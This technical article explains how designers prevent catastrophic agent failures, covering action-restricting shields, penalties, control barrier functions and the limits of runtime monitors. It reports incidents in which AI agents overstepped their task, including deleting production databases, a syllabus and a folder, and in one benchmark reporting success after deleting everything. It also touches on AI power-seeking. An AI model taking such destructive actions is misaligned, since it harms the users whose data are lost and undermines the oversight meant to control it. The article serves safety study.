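# Preventing catastrophic failures by restricting or re-ranking an agent's actions

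## Reachable trajectories and the failures at issue

In computer science, an agent is a system that chooses an action, observes the result, and chooses again until its task is over. The term covers robots, game-playing programs and, now that language models can operate terminals, mailboxes and databases, a good deal of office software. A user who notices an error in a chatbot's answer can discard the answer, but *Designing for Doubt* (2026) points out that when an agent makes an error, it has already changed something outside the conversation, and the change remains after the user notices the error.

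Some of those changes are ruinous, and designers have two basic ways to prevent them. They can remove the courses of action that lead to ruin, or they can leave every course open and change which one the agent prefers. A bank uses the first method when it caps the transfers a clerk can make, and the second when it cuts the clerk's bonus after a loss. The methods fail under different conditions. Explaining why requires a few terms, mostly from reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that trains agents by trial and error with numerical rewards.

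### States, actions and trajectories

Suppose an agent has to free space on a server. The disk is nearly full of old files that somebody still needs, and no copies exist.

A *state* is everything about the situation that affects what can happen next, which here means how full the disk is and whether there is a backup. An *action* is something the agent can do in a state, such as copying files or deleting them. A *transition* is the step from one state to the next. It may involve chance, so the same action in the same state can lead to different results. The *reward* is a number that scores each action. Together, these make a *Markov decision process*. In *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026) write it as a list of five items (*S*, *A*, *P*, *r*, *γ*): the states, the actions, the probability *P*(*s′*|*s*,*a*) of landing in state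 *s′* after action *a* in state *s*, the reward *r*(*s*,*a*), and a discount factor *γ* between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the probabilities depend only on the present state and action, so if it matters that the agent read a password ten steps ago, the state must include that fact.

An agent's *policy* is the rule it uses to choose its next action. Following the policy from the start of a task to its end produces a *trajectory*, which is a sequence of states and actions. The trajectory's *return* is the sum of its rewards, discounted if necessary. Here, an agent "prefers" one trajectory to another if it ranks the first higher by return, or by expected return when chance is involved. The word implies nothing about wishes or feelings. A language model at work usually receives no reward, so observers have to infer its ranking from what it does.

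In the server example, the agent first chooses whether to make a backup. If it makes one, it can then delete the old files for a reward of 8. If it skips the backup, it can delete the files itself or wait for the server's nightly clean-up to delete them. Either way, the data are lost and the reward is 10. The reward is lower with a backup because it counts only freed space, and the backup takes up two units. Freed space is a *proxy objective*, a measurable goal given to the agent in place of what its designers want, which is presumably a tidy server that still holds the data.

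The *reachable set* is all the trajectories the agent could bring about with its permitted actions. The server agent has three: back up and delete, skip and delete, skip and wait. The set depends on the world and the permitted actions, not on the agent's preferences. In most real tasks, it is too large to write out. An agent with ten actions available at each of 25 steps has 10²⁵ possible action sequences. Designers therefore remove actions rather than individual trajectories, which eliminates every trajectory that includes a removed action. Forbidding one of those ten actions throughout the run eliminates about 93% of the sequences, most of which may have been harmless.

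### What counts as a catastrophe

A *catastrophe* is an outcome that nobody can undo and whose harm outweighs the gains of ordinary success. Some researchers require only that the outcome be irreversible. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) apply the word to irreparable errors, such as a crash that a self-driving car cannot make up for however well it drives afterwards. The condition on harm matters in practice because sending an email is also irreversible, and an agent that had to avoid every irreversible action could not send one.

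People have to decide whether a harm is that large. *Trial without Error* (2017), an early experiment in preventing learning agents from taking catastrophic actions, used Atari games. Researchers do not normally mind if a program dies millions of times in these games, so the paper designated certain events as catastrophes: losing a life on the first level of *Road Runner*, shooting one's own barriers in *Space Invaders*, and letting the paddle drift near the bottom of the screen in *Pong*, which is not bad in the ordinary game.

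Irreversibility, by contrast, depends largely on the tools. *Revisable by Design* (2026) sorts an agent's actions by what it takes to reverse them. Some change nothing, some have an exact inverse, some can only be compensated for at some loss (for example, with a refund and an apology), and some have no remedy. Once an agent has taken an action of the last two kinds, better planning can't make it easier to reverse. Only different tools, or a workflow that puts the irreversible steps last, would have helped. In the server example, deleting the old files has an exact inverse if there is a backup, but no remedy otherwise.

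Some actions are also irreversible in a way that inspecting the tools will not reveal. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) tested agents on simulated office software in which some changes required a review board's approval. An agent that makes such a change without approval can restore the field's old value a second later, but it has still acted without authorisation. Whether this kind of harm is ever large enough to be a catastrophe depends on what the approval requirement was meant to protect.

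The error that leads to a catastrophe often comes before any visible harm. A *dead end* is a state that is not yet a catastrophe but from which no choice of actions avoids one. The server agent enters a dead end when it skips the backup. The files are still on the disk and nothing looks wrong, but every remaining action loses them. *Trial without Error* notes that in *Pong*, the error that loses a point may come hundreds of frames before the ball goes past. *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (2022) separates a car crash, which anybody can recognise, from the action after which it was unavoidable. Finding that action takes analysis, such as running a simulator backwards from the accident.

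Dead ends seem to exist outside games too. In *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*, Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021) searched for them in the records of intensive-care patients with sepsis. They count a state as a dead end only if the bad outcome follows with probability one, whatever treatment comes next. By their model's estimate, 12% of the treatments given to terminally ill patients reduced their chances of survival, some as early as 24 hours before death. These estimates come from past records and can't be tested by treating the same patients differently.

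An agent should stay inside the *safe set*, the states from which some choice of actions avoids catastrophe for good. It can leave the safe set with one bad choice, as the server agent does at its first step, and once it is in a dead end, no action can get it out.

### Removing a path and lowering its rank

*Restriction* removes actions, and the trajectories that require them, whatever the agent prefers. *Re-ranking* leaves the trajectories reachable but changes how the agent ranks them.

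If the server agent's designers forbid it to skip the backup, the only reachable trajectory is to back up and delete. The agent takes it, even though its ranking is unchanged and it would still score the forbidden path at 10. But the ban has to apply early enough. If the designers instead allowed the skip and forbade deleting files that have no backup, the agent would skip the backup, find the delete command blocked, and wait. The nightly clean-up would then destroy the files anyway. Designing a *shield*, a component outside the agent that blocks or replaces unsafe actions, therefore takes more than listing dangerous commands.

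Re-ranking leaves the skip available but makes it less attractive, usually by subtracting a penalty *p* from the return whenever the data are lost. Skipping is then worth 10 − *p* and backing up is still worth 8, so the agent prefers the backup when *p* is greater than 2.

| Trajectory | Data | Return, no penalty | Return, penalty of 1 | Return, penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Back up, then delete | kept | 8 | 8 | 8 |
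| Skip, then delete | lost | 10 | 9 | 7 |
| Skip, then wait | lost | 10 | 9 | 7 |

A penalty of 1 changes the scores but not the path taken. At exactly 2, the paths tie. Any penalty above 2 has the same effect, at least in a world this small.

The size of the penalty matters again when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose that skipping the backup loses the data only one time in ten, perhaps because a colleague usually has a copy. The state after the skip is then dangerous but no longer strictly a dead end. The agent now compares 8 for making the backup with 10 − 0.1*p* for skipping it, so it chooses the backup only if the penalty *p* exceeds 20. In general, whoever sets the penalty in advance has to make it larger than 2 divided by the probability of loss, so a one-in-a-thousand risk calls for a penalty above 2,000.

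The comparison also depends on the agent's own estimate of the probability of loss. Suppose the designers set the penalty at 30, well above 20. If the agent believes that the chance of loss is 5% rather than the true 10%, it values the skip at 10 − 1.5 = 8.5 and skips. The ban on skipping works regardless of what the agent believes. But in nine cases out of ten, it makes the agent give up two units of space for a backup that nobody needs. Giving up the space is worthwhile for irreplaceable data, but not for data worth 15 units, since the expected loss from skipping is then only 1.5.

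The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes a similar distinction in an essay on AI systems that might "go rogue" (roughly, seek power their developers did not mean them to have). Such a system goes rogue when it prefers its best rogue option to its best non-rogue option, and developers can influence that comparison by shaping the system's motivations or by controlling its options. His division doesn't exactly match restriction and re-ranking, because controlling options, for Carlsmith, includes making the cooperative option better, which doesn't remove any options. On the server, this would mean buying a second disk for backups. The backup would no longer take up freed space, so the safe path would rise from 8 to 10, and even a tiny penalty on data loss would then lead the agent to choose it. This is re-ranking because every path stays open, though it is done by changing the world instead of the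 agent.

### One destructive action

The shortest path to a catastrophe is a single action that causes it. In a well-documented case on 26 February 2026, the engineer Alexey Grigorev was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to move a website to Amazon's cloud service, AWS. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, Grigorev (2026) describes letting the agent operate Terraform, a program that builds and destroys cloud infrastructure from written instructions and keeps an inventory of what it manages.

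To save an estimated $5 to $10 a month, and against the agent's advice, Grigorev had put the new site into the same Terraform set-up as DataTalks.Club, a platform for online courses. He had also just changed computers and left the inventory on the old one, so Terraform had no record of the existing resources and began building everything again. Grigorev noticed the long list of new resources, stopped the process and told the agent to delete the duplicates. Meanwhile, he copied the old Terraform folder across and did not notice that the agent unpacked it and replaced the current inventory with the old one. The agent then said it would run `terraform destroy`, because removing the resources with Terraform would be cleaner than deleting them by other means. Grigorev found this logical and did not stop it. But the old inventory listed the live course platform, so the command deleted the platform's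 network, load balancers and database, which held two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries. The automatic snapshots were lost as well.

AWS support staff found a snapshot that Grigorev could not see from his own account, and they restored the database about 24 hours after the deletion, including 1,943,200 rows in one table. The outcome was not a catastrophe in the strict sense because AWS had a copy he had not known about. Without it, he writes, the loss would have been permanent for the older courses.

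The incident involved no break-in, and the agent did not circumvent any safeguards. Nolan (2026) reported in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* that Claude Code has settings that let a user make it ask before taking certain actions, and that some programmers prefer to let it run without asking, partly to save time. Grigorev told her he hoped others would learn from his mistakes. His remedy was mostly to restrict what agents could do. He no longer lets them run Terraform commands, reviews every plan by hand, has turned on deletion protection in both Terraform and AWS, and keeps backups that Terraform does not manage.

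A rule against `terraform destroy` would have saved the database, but it would also have blocked the same command a little earlier, when the inventory held only the duplicates and the command would have done what he wanted. It is much less clear that a penalty on data loss would have helped, because it would have changed the agent's choice only if the agent foresaw the loss. The reason the agent gave suggests that it saw the command as a tidier way to remove duplicates. A penalty on running any broad deletion without first checking its scope might have worked.

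Some deletions are less clear examples of an agent using permissions it legitimately had. In April 2026 a coding agent at the software company PocketOS deleted the production database and its backups with a single call. According to Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously*, the agent used an access token that was intended for a limited function but carried far broader rights. Later in the year Claude deleted a current syllabus and a set of lecture notes belonging to William Baude, a law professor who had asked it to update page numbers. He recovered the files through Dropbox, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*.

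In those cases the agent was confused about something or exceeded its task. Agents also carry out destructive instructions that they understand. One test in the benchmark *AgentAbstain* (2026) begins with a request to archive a single file and escalates to deleting everything in the documents folder, a jump that should raise suspicion of a mistake. Google's Gemini 3 Flash deleted everything without asking, including the archive it had just made, and reported success. In another test a model went ahead with a $5 million transfer, which failed only because the account did not hold enough money. Re-ranking looks more promising here, since an agent that put some weight on irreversible loss would have had a reason to stop and ask. Requiring confirmation for mass deletions and large payments would also work, and would not depend on the agent's judgement.

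### Other routes to a catastrophe

Harm can also come from a sequence of individually harmless actions. *SafetyDrift* (2026) defines this as a trace that violates a safety requirement even though every action in it passes a safety check in its immediate context. For example, reading an internal document and sending an email are each fine, but an agent that reads a document containing passwords and then sends an email may leak them. A restriction that examines one action at a time will allow this, so it has to take account of the history, for example by blocking outgoing email once the agent has read a secret. A penalty has to apply to the combined result, and the agent has to predict that result.

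There is often time to intervene before an agent causes harm. *PASTABench* (2026), a collection of 1,139 multi-turn trajectories, marks in each the turn at which the first observable sign of risk appears and the turn at which continuing would lead to irreversible harm. A monitor has to act between those two turns. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that long-running models' persistence gives them more opportunities for unwanted actions, which is one argument for limiting how long an agent runs without a human.

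*Harm done while exploring* arises because an agent that learns by trial and error learns partly from its mistakes, and some mistakes are catastrophic. Plaut and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a problem called "Heaven or Hell", in which an agent must choose between two actions without knowing which leads to high reward forever and which to low reward forever. An untried action may be the only route to high reward, but trying it may lock the agent into low reward. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) observes that most of learning theory avoids this problem by assuming either that no action has irreversible effects or that someone resets the agent at the start of every episode. Restriction protects an exploring agent from dangers that somebody already knows about. Re-ranking helps here only if the agent starts out wary of unfamiliar actions, because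 a penalty that it discovers only by incurring it comes after the catastrophe.

An agent may also know what it is doing and choose *an extreme plan that a flawed proxy favours*. With more tools, the server agent will find that wiping the whole disk frees far more space than clearing out old files. The extra space can outweigh a penalty for losing the old files, and that penalty doesn't cover the mail archive on the same disk. If the designers ban the wipe, the agent will choose the plan that scores next best, which may be wiping everything except one folder. Restriction works to the extent that the designers anticipated the bad plans. Re-ranking can correct the proxy, if they know what is missing from it, or limit how far the agent pursues it.

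*Deliberate power-seeking* worries Carlsmith because a sufficiently capable system might use strategies that people could neither have devised nor recognise as they unfolded. Restriction then requires overseers to close paths they cannot see. Re-ranking could in principle leave those paths open but make them unattractive, provided that the overseers can tell whether it worked.

The last kind of failure is *harm through inaction or through events the agent does not control*. If the server fills up while the agent deliberates, the database may crash, and forbidding deletions makes that more likely. A restriction can rule out waiting only where another action is both permitted and safe. A penalty on the crash works better because it gives the agent a reason to act in time. Neither method does much against pure bad luck. Fatemi and colleagues split the lowest achievable probability of a bad outcome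 after a given treatment into three parts: the chance that the treatment leads straight to the outcome, the chance that it leads into a dead end, and the chance that the patient dies later even if every later treatment is the best available. An agent can sometimes pick the action that minimizes the last chance, but it cannot always reduce it to zero. For example, a server agent that has done everything right can still lose the data if the original disk and the backup fail on the same night.

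## How a shield decides which actions to block

The server example has only three trajectories, so anyone can spot the dead end. A satellite or a car has far too many states to check by eye, so a program has to find the dead ends. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) described how to build a shield before the agent takes its first action, and many later shields are built the same way. The designers state the safety requirement and model the environment. A program then marks the bad states, searches backwards from them for every dead end, and permits only the actions that keep the agent in the remaining safe set.

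### Searching backwards from the bad states

The requirement has to be precise enough for a program to check. Alshiekh and colleagues write it in temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always" and "at the next step" to ordinary true-or-false statements. On the server, the requirement might be that at least one copy of the old files always exists. Their own example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. The level must always stay above 0 and below 100, and whenever the inflow valve opens or closes, it must keep its new setting for at least three seconds to limit wear. These requirements are all *safety properties*, which formally means that any violation can be detected after finitely many steps.

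Whether an action breaks the three-second rule depends on how recently the valve moved. The program keeps track of this by translating the rule into an *automaton*, a simple machine that moves between a fixed number of states as events occur. An automaton with only two states could help enforce a rule against emailing secrets by recording whether an office agent has read a password.

The model of the environment can omit anything that doesn't affect the requirement. For the tank, it specifies an inflow of 1 to 2 litres per second when the valve is open, and an outflow of 0 to 1 litres per second. It omits the heater's energy use, which the agent is meant to learn about. But the model must be conservative, meaning that any sequence of events that can happen in reality can also happen in the model.

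The program combines the automaton and the model into a game between the agent, which chooses actions, and the environment, which chooses among the outcomes the model allows. The program treats the environment as an opponent. It first marks as bad every state that breaks the requirement, then adds every state from which the environment can force a bad outcome whatever the agent does. Each addition may leave another state with no action that is sure to avoid the bad states, so the program repeats this step until there are no more states to add. The remaining states form the safe set. In each of them, the shield permits exactly those actions that keep the agent in the safe set, whatever the environment does next.

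The server example needs five states:

| State | Where each action leads | Result of the search |
|---|---|---|
| Undecided: files on disk, no copy | back up → Protected; skip → Unprotected | safe, but the shield blocks "skip" |
| Protected: files on disk, copy exists | delete → Cleared | safe |
| Cleared: files deleted, copy exists | task over | safe |
| Unprotected: files on disk, no copy, clean-up due | delete → Lost; wait → Lost | dead end, added in round 1 |
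| Lost: no copy anywhere | none | bad from the start |

In round 1, the program adds the Unprotected state to the bad set because both of its actions end in loss. In round 2, it finds that skipping in the Undecided state now leads into the bad set. Backing up does not, so the Undecided state stays safe and the shield blocks only skipping there. The search stops because nothing else changes.

Without the backward search, a shield would block only actions that immediately cause a loss. It would fail in the same way as the ban on deleting files without a backup, because the agent could still skip the backup and wait for the clean-up. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) describes the fundamental problem of safety-critical control as actions that look harmless but lead to dead ends.

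The water tank has the same problem. Opening the valve at 94 litres is unsafe, even though the tank has room for more water, because the agent must then leave the valve open for three seconds. In that time, 6 litres could flow in while none flows out, which would bring the level to the forbidden 100. The shield that Alshiekh and colleagues computed therefore blocks opening the valve at any level above 93. Their program computed it in less than a second by searching a game of 602 states.

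### Offering a list or correcting a choice

A shield can act before or after the agent chooses an action. If it acts before, it gives the agent a list of safe actions at each step, and the agent picks one. This is equivalent to putting the agent in a different Markov decision process that has no unsafe actions. Alshiekh and colleagues point out that a learning algorithm guaranteed to converge in ordinary Markov decision processes will therefore also converge here, provided that it can observe both the shield's state and the environment's.

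If the shield acts after the agent chooses, the agent can choose from the full range of actions. The shield passes a safe choice on and replaces an unsafe one. For example, if a server agent chose to skip the backup, the shield would replace that choice with making one. This works even if the agent's policy is already fixed and the agent has no information about the shield. The designers have to decide how to choose the replacement. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, suggest a fixed harmless action such as braking, the least risky action available, or the safe action that the agent values most. Alshiekh and colleagues also let the agent submit a ranked list of actions, and the shield executes the first safe one.

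They prove that their shields have two properties, which they call correctness and minimal interference. Correctness means that the shielded agent never breaks the requirement. From a safe state, every permitted action leads to another safe state, whatever the environment does. Every safe state also has at least one permitted action, because the backward search would have removed a state without one. So an agent that starts in the safe set never leaves it and never runs out of permitted actions. This argument doesn't depend on the agent's rewards or on how much it has learned, so the guarantee also covers an agent that is still choosing at random.

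Minimal interference means that the shield blocks only the actions it must block to prevent violations. For each blocked action, there is at least one environment, consistent with the model and all observations so far, in which the action carries a real chance of a violation no matter what the agent does afterwards. A shield that allowed any of these actions would therefore fail in at least one of the environments it was meant for.

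A shield is "minimal" only relative to its model. If the server's model doesn't include a copy on a colleague's computer, the shield will stop the agent from skipping the backup even on days when the copy exists, and it will still satisfy the theorem. A shield built from a crude model can therefore be provably minimal but have very little *permissiveness*, the amount of safe behaviour that a restriction still allows.

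### Cars and other continuous systems

Suppose a car is travelling at *v* = 20 m/s towards a stationary lorry 30 m ahead, with no room to steer around it. If its brakes can slow it by at most *a* = 5 m/s², it needs *v*²/(2*a*) = 400/10 = 40 m to stop. The car has not hit anything yet, but it is already in a dead end, because even with the brakes fully on it will hit the lorry at 10 m/s.

Distance and speed vary continuously, so a program can't list the states one by one. Control engineers call the safe set of such a system its *viability kernel* and have other ways of finding it. *Robust Control Barrier-Value Functions for Safety-Critical Control* (2021) explains that all the states outside the kernel form the *backward reachable tube* of the failure, which contains the dead ends and the failure itself. For a car at distance *d* from the lorry, the boundary between the kernel and the tube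 is the curve *d* = *v*²/(2*a*).

*Hamilton-Jacobi reachability* computes this boundary. It starts with a function ℓ(*x*) that measures how far state *x* is from failure and is negative once the system has failed. It then assigns each state a value, which *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026) writes as

*V*(*x*) = sup over controls of [inf over time of ℓ].

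The inner part is the system's smallest margin from failure under a given series of controls, and the outer part picks the series that makes this margin as large as possible. States with *V* ≥ 0 are safe. For the car, ℓ is the distance to the lorry and the best control is full braking, so *V* = *d* − *v*²/(2*a*). At 20 m/s, *V* is 10 m when the lorry is 50 m away and −10 m when it is 30 m away.

When wind or a slippery surface can interfere, engineers treat the calculation as a zero-sum game between the control and the disturbance, as in *Timely Activation of Safety Filters via One-Step Reachability Expansion* (2026). This is the continuous form of the game against the environment, and it gives a similar guarantee. According to *One Filter to Deploy Them All* (2024), a system that starts outside the tube and applies the computed control whenever it reaches the tube's edge stays safe even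 under the worst disturbance in the model. The drawback is that the calculation takes a long time for systems with many dimensions, as *Recurrent Control Barrier Functions* (2025) notes.

A *control barrier function* can avoid solving the whole game. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, survey this method, which grew out of a theorem that the mathematician Mitio Nagumo proved in the 1940s. The engineer chooses a smooth function *h* that is zero on the edge of the intended safe set, positive inside it and negative outside. The controller must then always satisfy

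d*h*/d*t* ≥ −α(*h*),

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. Far inside the set, *h* is large and the condition lets it fall quickly. Near the edge it may fall only slowly, and at the edge, where *h* = 0, it may not fall at all. If some available control satisfies the condition in every state, any controller that keeps to it and does not change too abruptly will keep the system in the set for good. (The theorem also requires that the gradient of *h* is not zero on the edge.)

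Distance alone will not do as *h* for the car, because no brake can stop the distance from shrinking while the car is still moving forward. Ames and colleagues describe a way round this. The engineer picks a backup manoeuvre, here full braking, and defines *h* as the smallest distance that would occur if the car began the manoeuvre now. That gives *h* = *d* − *v*²/(2*a*) again. If α(*h*) is simply *h* per second, the condition requires braking of at least *a*(1 − *h*/*v*), which at 20 m/s works out as follows:

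| Distance to lorry | *h* | Least braking allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 80 m | 40 m | none; the car may accelerate at up to 5 m/s² |
| 60 m | 20 m | 0 m/s² |
| 50 m | 10 m | 2.5 m/s² |
| 40 m | 0 m | 5 m/s² |
| 30 m | −10 m | 7.5 m/s², more than the brakes can deliver |

A program can apply this condition to any existing controller by finding, at each moment, the permitted control closest to the one the controller proposes. If the driver wants to coast at 50 m, the program brakes at only 2.5 m/s². The pure Hamilton-Jacobi control brakes much harder. It never lets *V* fall, so it would brake the car fully at any distance. Engineers therefore usually switch it on only near the boundary, so the car goes from no braking to full braking at 40 m.

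### Experiments with shielded agents

Pranger and Könighofer tested shields in MiniGridSafe, a collection of small grid worlds to which they added slippery floors and moving opponents. In one world, an agent had to reach a goal along a path beside lava, with a 10% chance of slipping north or south on the slippery tiles. It received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for falling in. For each action, the researchers computed the probability that the agent would ever touch lava if it took that action and then behaved as safely as possible. One shield blocked actions with a risk above 1%, and another blocked those above 0.1%.

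Averaged over five training runs, both shielded agents earned high rewards early and fell into the lava only a few times. The unshielded agent eventually earned a reasonable reward, but it kept falling in throughout training. In the other world, an opponent patrolled the grid and the shield allowed no risk of capture. The opponent followed a fixed route, but in the model it could move in whatever way was worst for the agent. The shielded agent soon learned to reach the goal and kept clear of the opponent, while the unshielded agent was still getting caught at the end.

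These results show what a shield can do with an accurate model. MiniGridSafe generates the model directly from the program that runs the grid world, so the model is guaranteed to match the grid world.

Alshiekh and colleagues had earlier tried a much cruder model with a simulated car that learned to drive around a block. The shield's only input was which side of the car had a wall within 60 pixels. The shielded car never crashed, while the unshielded one was still crashing when training ended. They also compared shielding with penalizing unsafe actions, using a robot that had to visit parts of a grid in order without hitting walls or lingering on bombs. An unshielded robot with large penalties for unsafe actions never reached the highest reward. A shielded robot reached it, and so did an unshielded robot with ordinary penalties, but only after making unsafe moves. In this task, penalties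 large enough to discourage unsafe actions also discouraged some useful behaviour.

*Shielded Deep Reinforcement Learning for Complex Spacecraft Tasking* (Reed, Schaub and Lahijanian, 2024) describes a harder test. The agent controlled a simulated satellite that had to photograph targets on Earth at least five times, alternating between two imaging modes. It could also charge its batteries or slow its reaction wheels, the spinning wheels that turn the craft. It had to keep the charge from falling below 20% and the wheel speed from rising above 80% of its maximum. The full simulation has many variables, so the shield used a 100-state model that recorded only charge, wheel speed and rotation rate. The researchers estimated the model's probabilities by running the simulator 10,000 times for each action in each state.

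A shield that ruled out every possible violation never found a safe action in this model, so Reed and colleagues accepted a risk of up to 5% and compared three ways of applying it. The *one-step* shield allows an action if the risk of a violation at the next step is below 5%, even if the action leads to a state with no safe action. The *two-step* shield works backwards, adding every state with no permitted action to the unsafe set until the set stops growing, so it can look more than two steps ahead. The *dynamic-programming* shield allows an action only if the lowest achievable probability of a violation over a longer horizon is below 5%.

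The table gives results from 1,000 simulated missions for each combination, with 90 actions per mission. In every case, the agent's reward during training depended on both the safety requirement and the photographs. "Corrections" is the average number of actions the shield replaced per mission in which the agent completed the task.

| Shield in use | Agent trained without it: task done | Requirement broken | Corrections | Agent trained with it: task done | Requirement broken | Corrections |
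|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.9% | 11.7% | – | – | – | – |
| One-step | 85.9% | 0.6% | 3.7 | 74.9% | 0.6% | 48.6 |
| Two-step | 86.2% | 0.9% | 3.9 | 72.6% | 1.2% | 47.1 |
| Dynamic programming | 85.2% | 0.4% | 3.8 | 73.4% | 0.2% | 49.1 |

All three shields cut violations to about 1% or less, and the spacecraft never failed in a shielded mission. Adding a shield to an agent trained without one lowered its task completion rate by about five percentage points. An agent rewarded only for the photographs needed protection more. Without a shield, it broke the requirement in 55.3% of missions and lost the spacecraft in 10.9%. With a shield, it broke the requirement in at most 0.6% of missions, but its task completion rate fell from 92.7% to about 80%.

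The one-step shield did as well as the others on the satellite, although a one-step shield does badly on the server. The shields' violations differed by only a handful of missions per thousand, too few to rank them. Reed and colleagues suspect that their model exaggerates the dangers, which makes all three shields similarly cautious. It may also matter that charge and wheel speed tend to drift towards their limits, so a satellite close to one can often still recover, whereas the server can reach a dead end without warning.

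The number of states limits all these methods. Pranger and Könighofer's tool has to represent each state explicitly, so it only works in small environments. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022), in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, instead compute the shield while the agent is running, and only for states it could reach soon. They tested this on a two-player version of the game *Snake*, in which the shield had to prevent collisions. Looking up to 17 steps ahead always took less than a second, though the time grew exponentially with the number of steps. They compare this with an earlier shield for a similar problem, which looked 10 steps ahead and took about six hours to compute in advance. When the shield looked 15 steps ahead, a simple shielded agent won 96 of 100 games, against 54 for an unshielded one. However, a shield that looks only a limited number of steps ahead can't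 detect a dead end whose consequences come later.

### What an agent behind a shield fails to learn

The right-hand half of the spacecraft table shows agents trained with the shield in place. They completed fewer tasks, and the shield replaced more than half of their actions. Reed and colleagues do not penalize the agent when the shield corrects it, and they conclude that the agent learns to rely on the shield.

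Suppose the server's agent chooses to skip the backup, the shield makes the backup instead, and the agent credits the resulting reward of 8 to its own choice. It will learn that skipping is worth 8, exactly as much as backing up. This mistake is harmless while the shield is in place, but if someone removes the shield, the agent has no reason to prefer the safe action. Alshiekh and colleagues say that assigning rewards this way makes the agent's final policy likely to include unsafe choices. Their alternative is to penalize the agent for the blocked action, so that it can learn to avoid the action without experiencing the consequences. Even then, they cannot guarantee that it will, and the shield has to stay on after training.

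Könighofer and colleagues call a shield that gives such penalties an *informed* shield. They tested the idea on a *Snake* agent whose rewards encouraged it to take risks by cutting off its opponent. The agent received 100 points for a win, lost 100 for a defeat and, behind an informed shield, lost another 100 for every blocked action. A strict informed shield blocked actions with more than a 1% risk of collision, and a lenient one blocked those above 50%. After training, each agent played 1,000 games without a shield and 1,000 with a strict one:

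| Shield during training | Wins without a shield | Wins with a shield |
|---|---|---|
| None | 870 | 913 |
| Ordinary | 698 | 906 |
| Informed, strict | 776 | 919 |
| Informed, lenient | 741 | 925 |

The penalties helped, but the agent trained without any shield still performed best when the shield was removed. Könighofer and colleagues tentatively suggest that this is because its penalties were easier to learn from. An unshielded agent that runs into the other snake is penalised immediately for the move that caused the crash, whereas an informed shield penalises an earlier move that might have led to a crash several steps later. With the shield on, the four agents perform almost equally well, so shielded games alone don't reveal how much the agents differ.

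This makes it hard to use a shield during training and then remove it. In the spacecraft experiment, the best combination was to train without a shield, with safety included in the reward, and add the shield for the mission. This approach allows violations during training, which is acceptable in a simulator but defeats much of the shield's purpose when the agent has to learn on a real machine.

### If the model is wrong

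A shield's correctness depends on its model allowing for everything the real environment can do. Suppose the designers of the server's shield don't know about the nightly clean-up. In their model, waiting in the Unprotected state changes nothing, so the state is not a dead end. The backward search makes no error on this model, but the shield lets the agent skip the backup, and the files are lost overnight.

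A shield for Grigorev's website migration could have failed in a similar way. If its model had treated Terraform's inventory as fixed, the shield would have classed the destroy command as a safe removal of duplicates. The command was safe only until the agent replaced the inventory with the old one.

Numerical errors matter too. Suppose a wet road reduces the car's maximum braking from 5 to 4 m/s², so it needs 50 m to stop from 20 m/s. A shield designed for a dry road starts braking only 40 m from the lorry, so the car will hit it at about 9 m/s even under maximum braking. The designers could assume 4 m/s² instead, but then the shield would intervene 10 m too early whenever the road is dry.

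Another weakness of Alshiekh and colleagues' shield is that it stops blocking actions after any event that its model rules out. They require the shield to work only in environments that fit the model, so their construction counts such an event as a win for the agent. But the event shows that the designers misunderstood the environment, and a more cautious design would respond by switching to a fallback action and alerting a person.

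Alshiekh and colleagues call the need for a model the main downside of their approach. They also argue that a model is unavoidable wherever an action's safety depends on the state of the environment, because without some model there is no way to tell which actions to allow. Some researchers have shields learn from experience which actions to block, but then whether a shield blocks a dangerous action depends on whether that experience included the danger.

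## What blocking can and cannot guarantee

Even with a perfect model, a shield can't enforce everything its designers might want. Blocking can guarantee that the server agent never loses the old files, but not that the agent eventually finishes the job or that a password it has read has no influence on what it tells outsiders. If the designers accept a small risk of loss in exchange for a more useful agent, any shield that always keeps the risk below their limit will sometimes interfere with an agent whose risk was already below it. Computer scientists have proved all of these limits.

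### What a monitor can enforce by halting

Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, considered a monitor that watches a program's steps as they happen and halts the program when the next step would break a requirement. Firewalls and most of an operating system's protections work this way. The monitor knows which steps the program has taken. It doesn't know what the program will do later, or what it would have done in other circumstances. Schneider concluded that the monitor can enforce a requirement only under these conditions:

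- One trajectory is enough to tell whether the program broke the requirement.
- If the beginning of a trajectory breaks the requirement, no continuation repairs it. The monitor can't let a violation pass in the hope that a later step will put it right, because the program might stop before that step.
- Every violation shows after finitely many steps.

Together, these conditions define a safety property, so a monitor that can only halt a program can enforce only safety properties. It can't enforce all of them, though. Schneider's example is a rule that nobody may wait more than a set number of seconds for a resource. This is a safety property because any violation is detectable as soon as the time is up, but the monitor can't enforce it because time keeps passing after the program halts. If the limit counted the program's own steps instead of seconds, the monitor could enforce it by halting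 the program before the count ran out. Similarly, the monitor can't guarantee that the server's disk never fills up, because users can keep uploading files after the agent is halted.

"The agent eventually frees the space" is a *liveness property*, a requirement that any finite beginning could still go on to satisfy. It is not a safety property, because an agent that has idled for a year could still start deleting tomorrow, so no finite stretch of idling proves a violation. In Schneider's example, a company has taken a customer's payment and must eventually provide the service. A monitor can block every action except providing the service, but the company can still do nothing. Adding a deadline would turn the requirement into a safety property, but again one that can be violated just by time passing.

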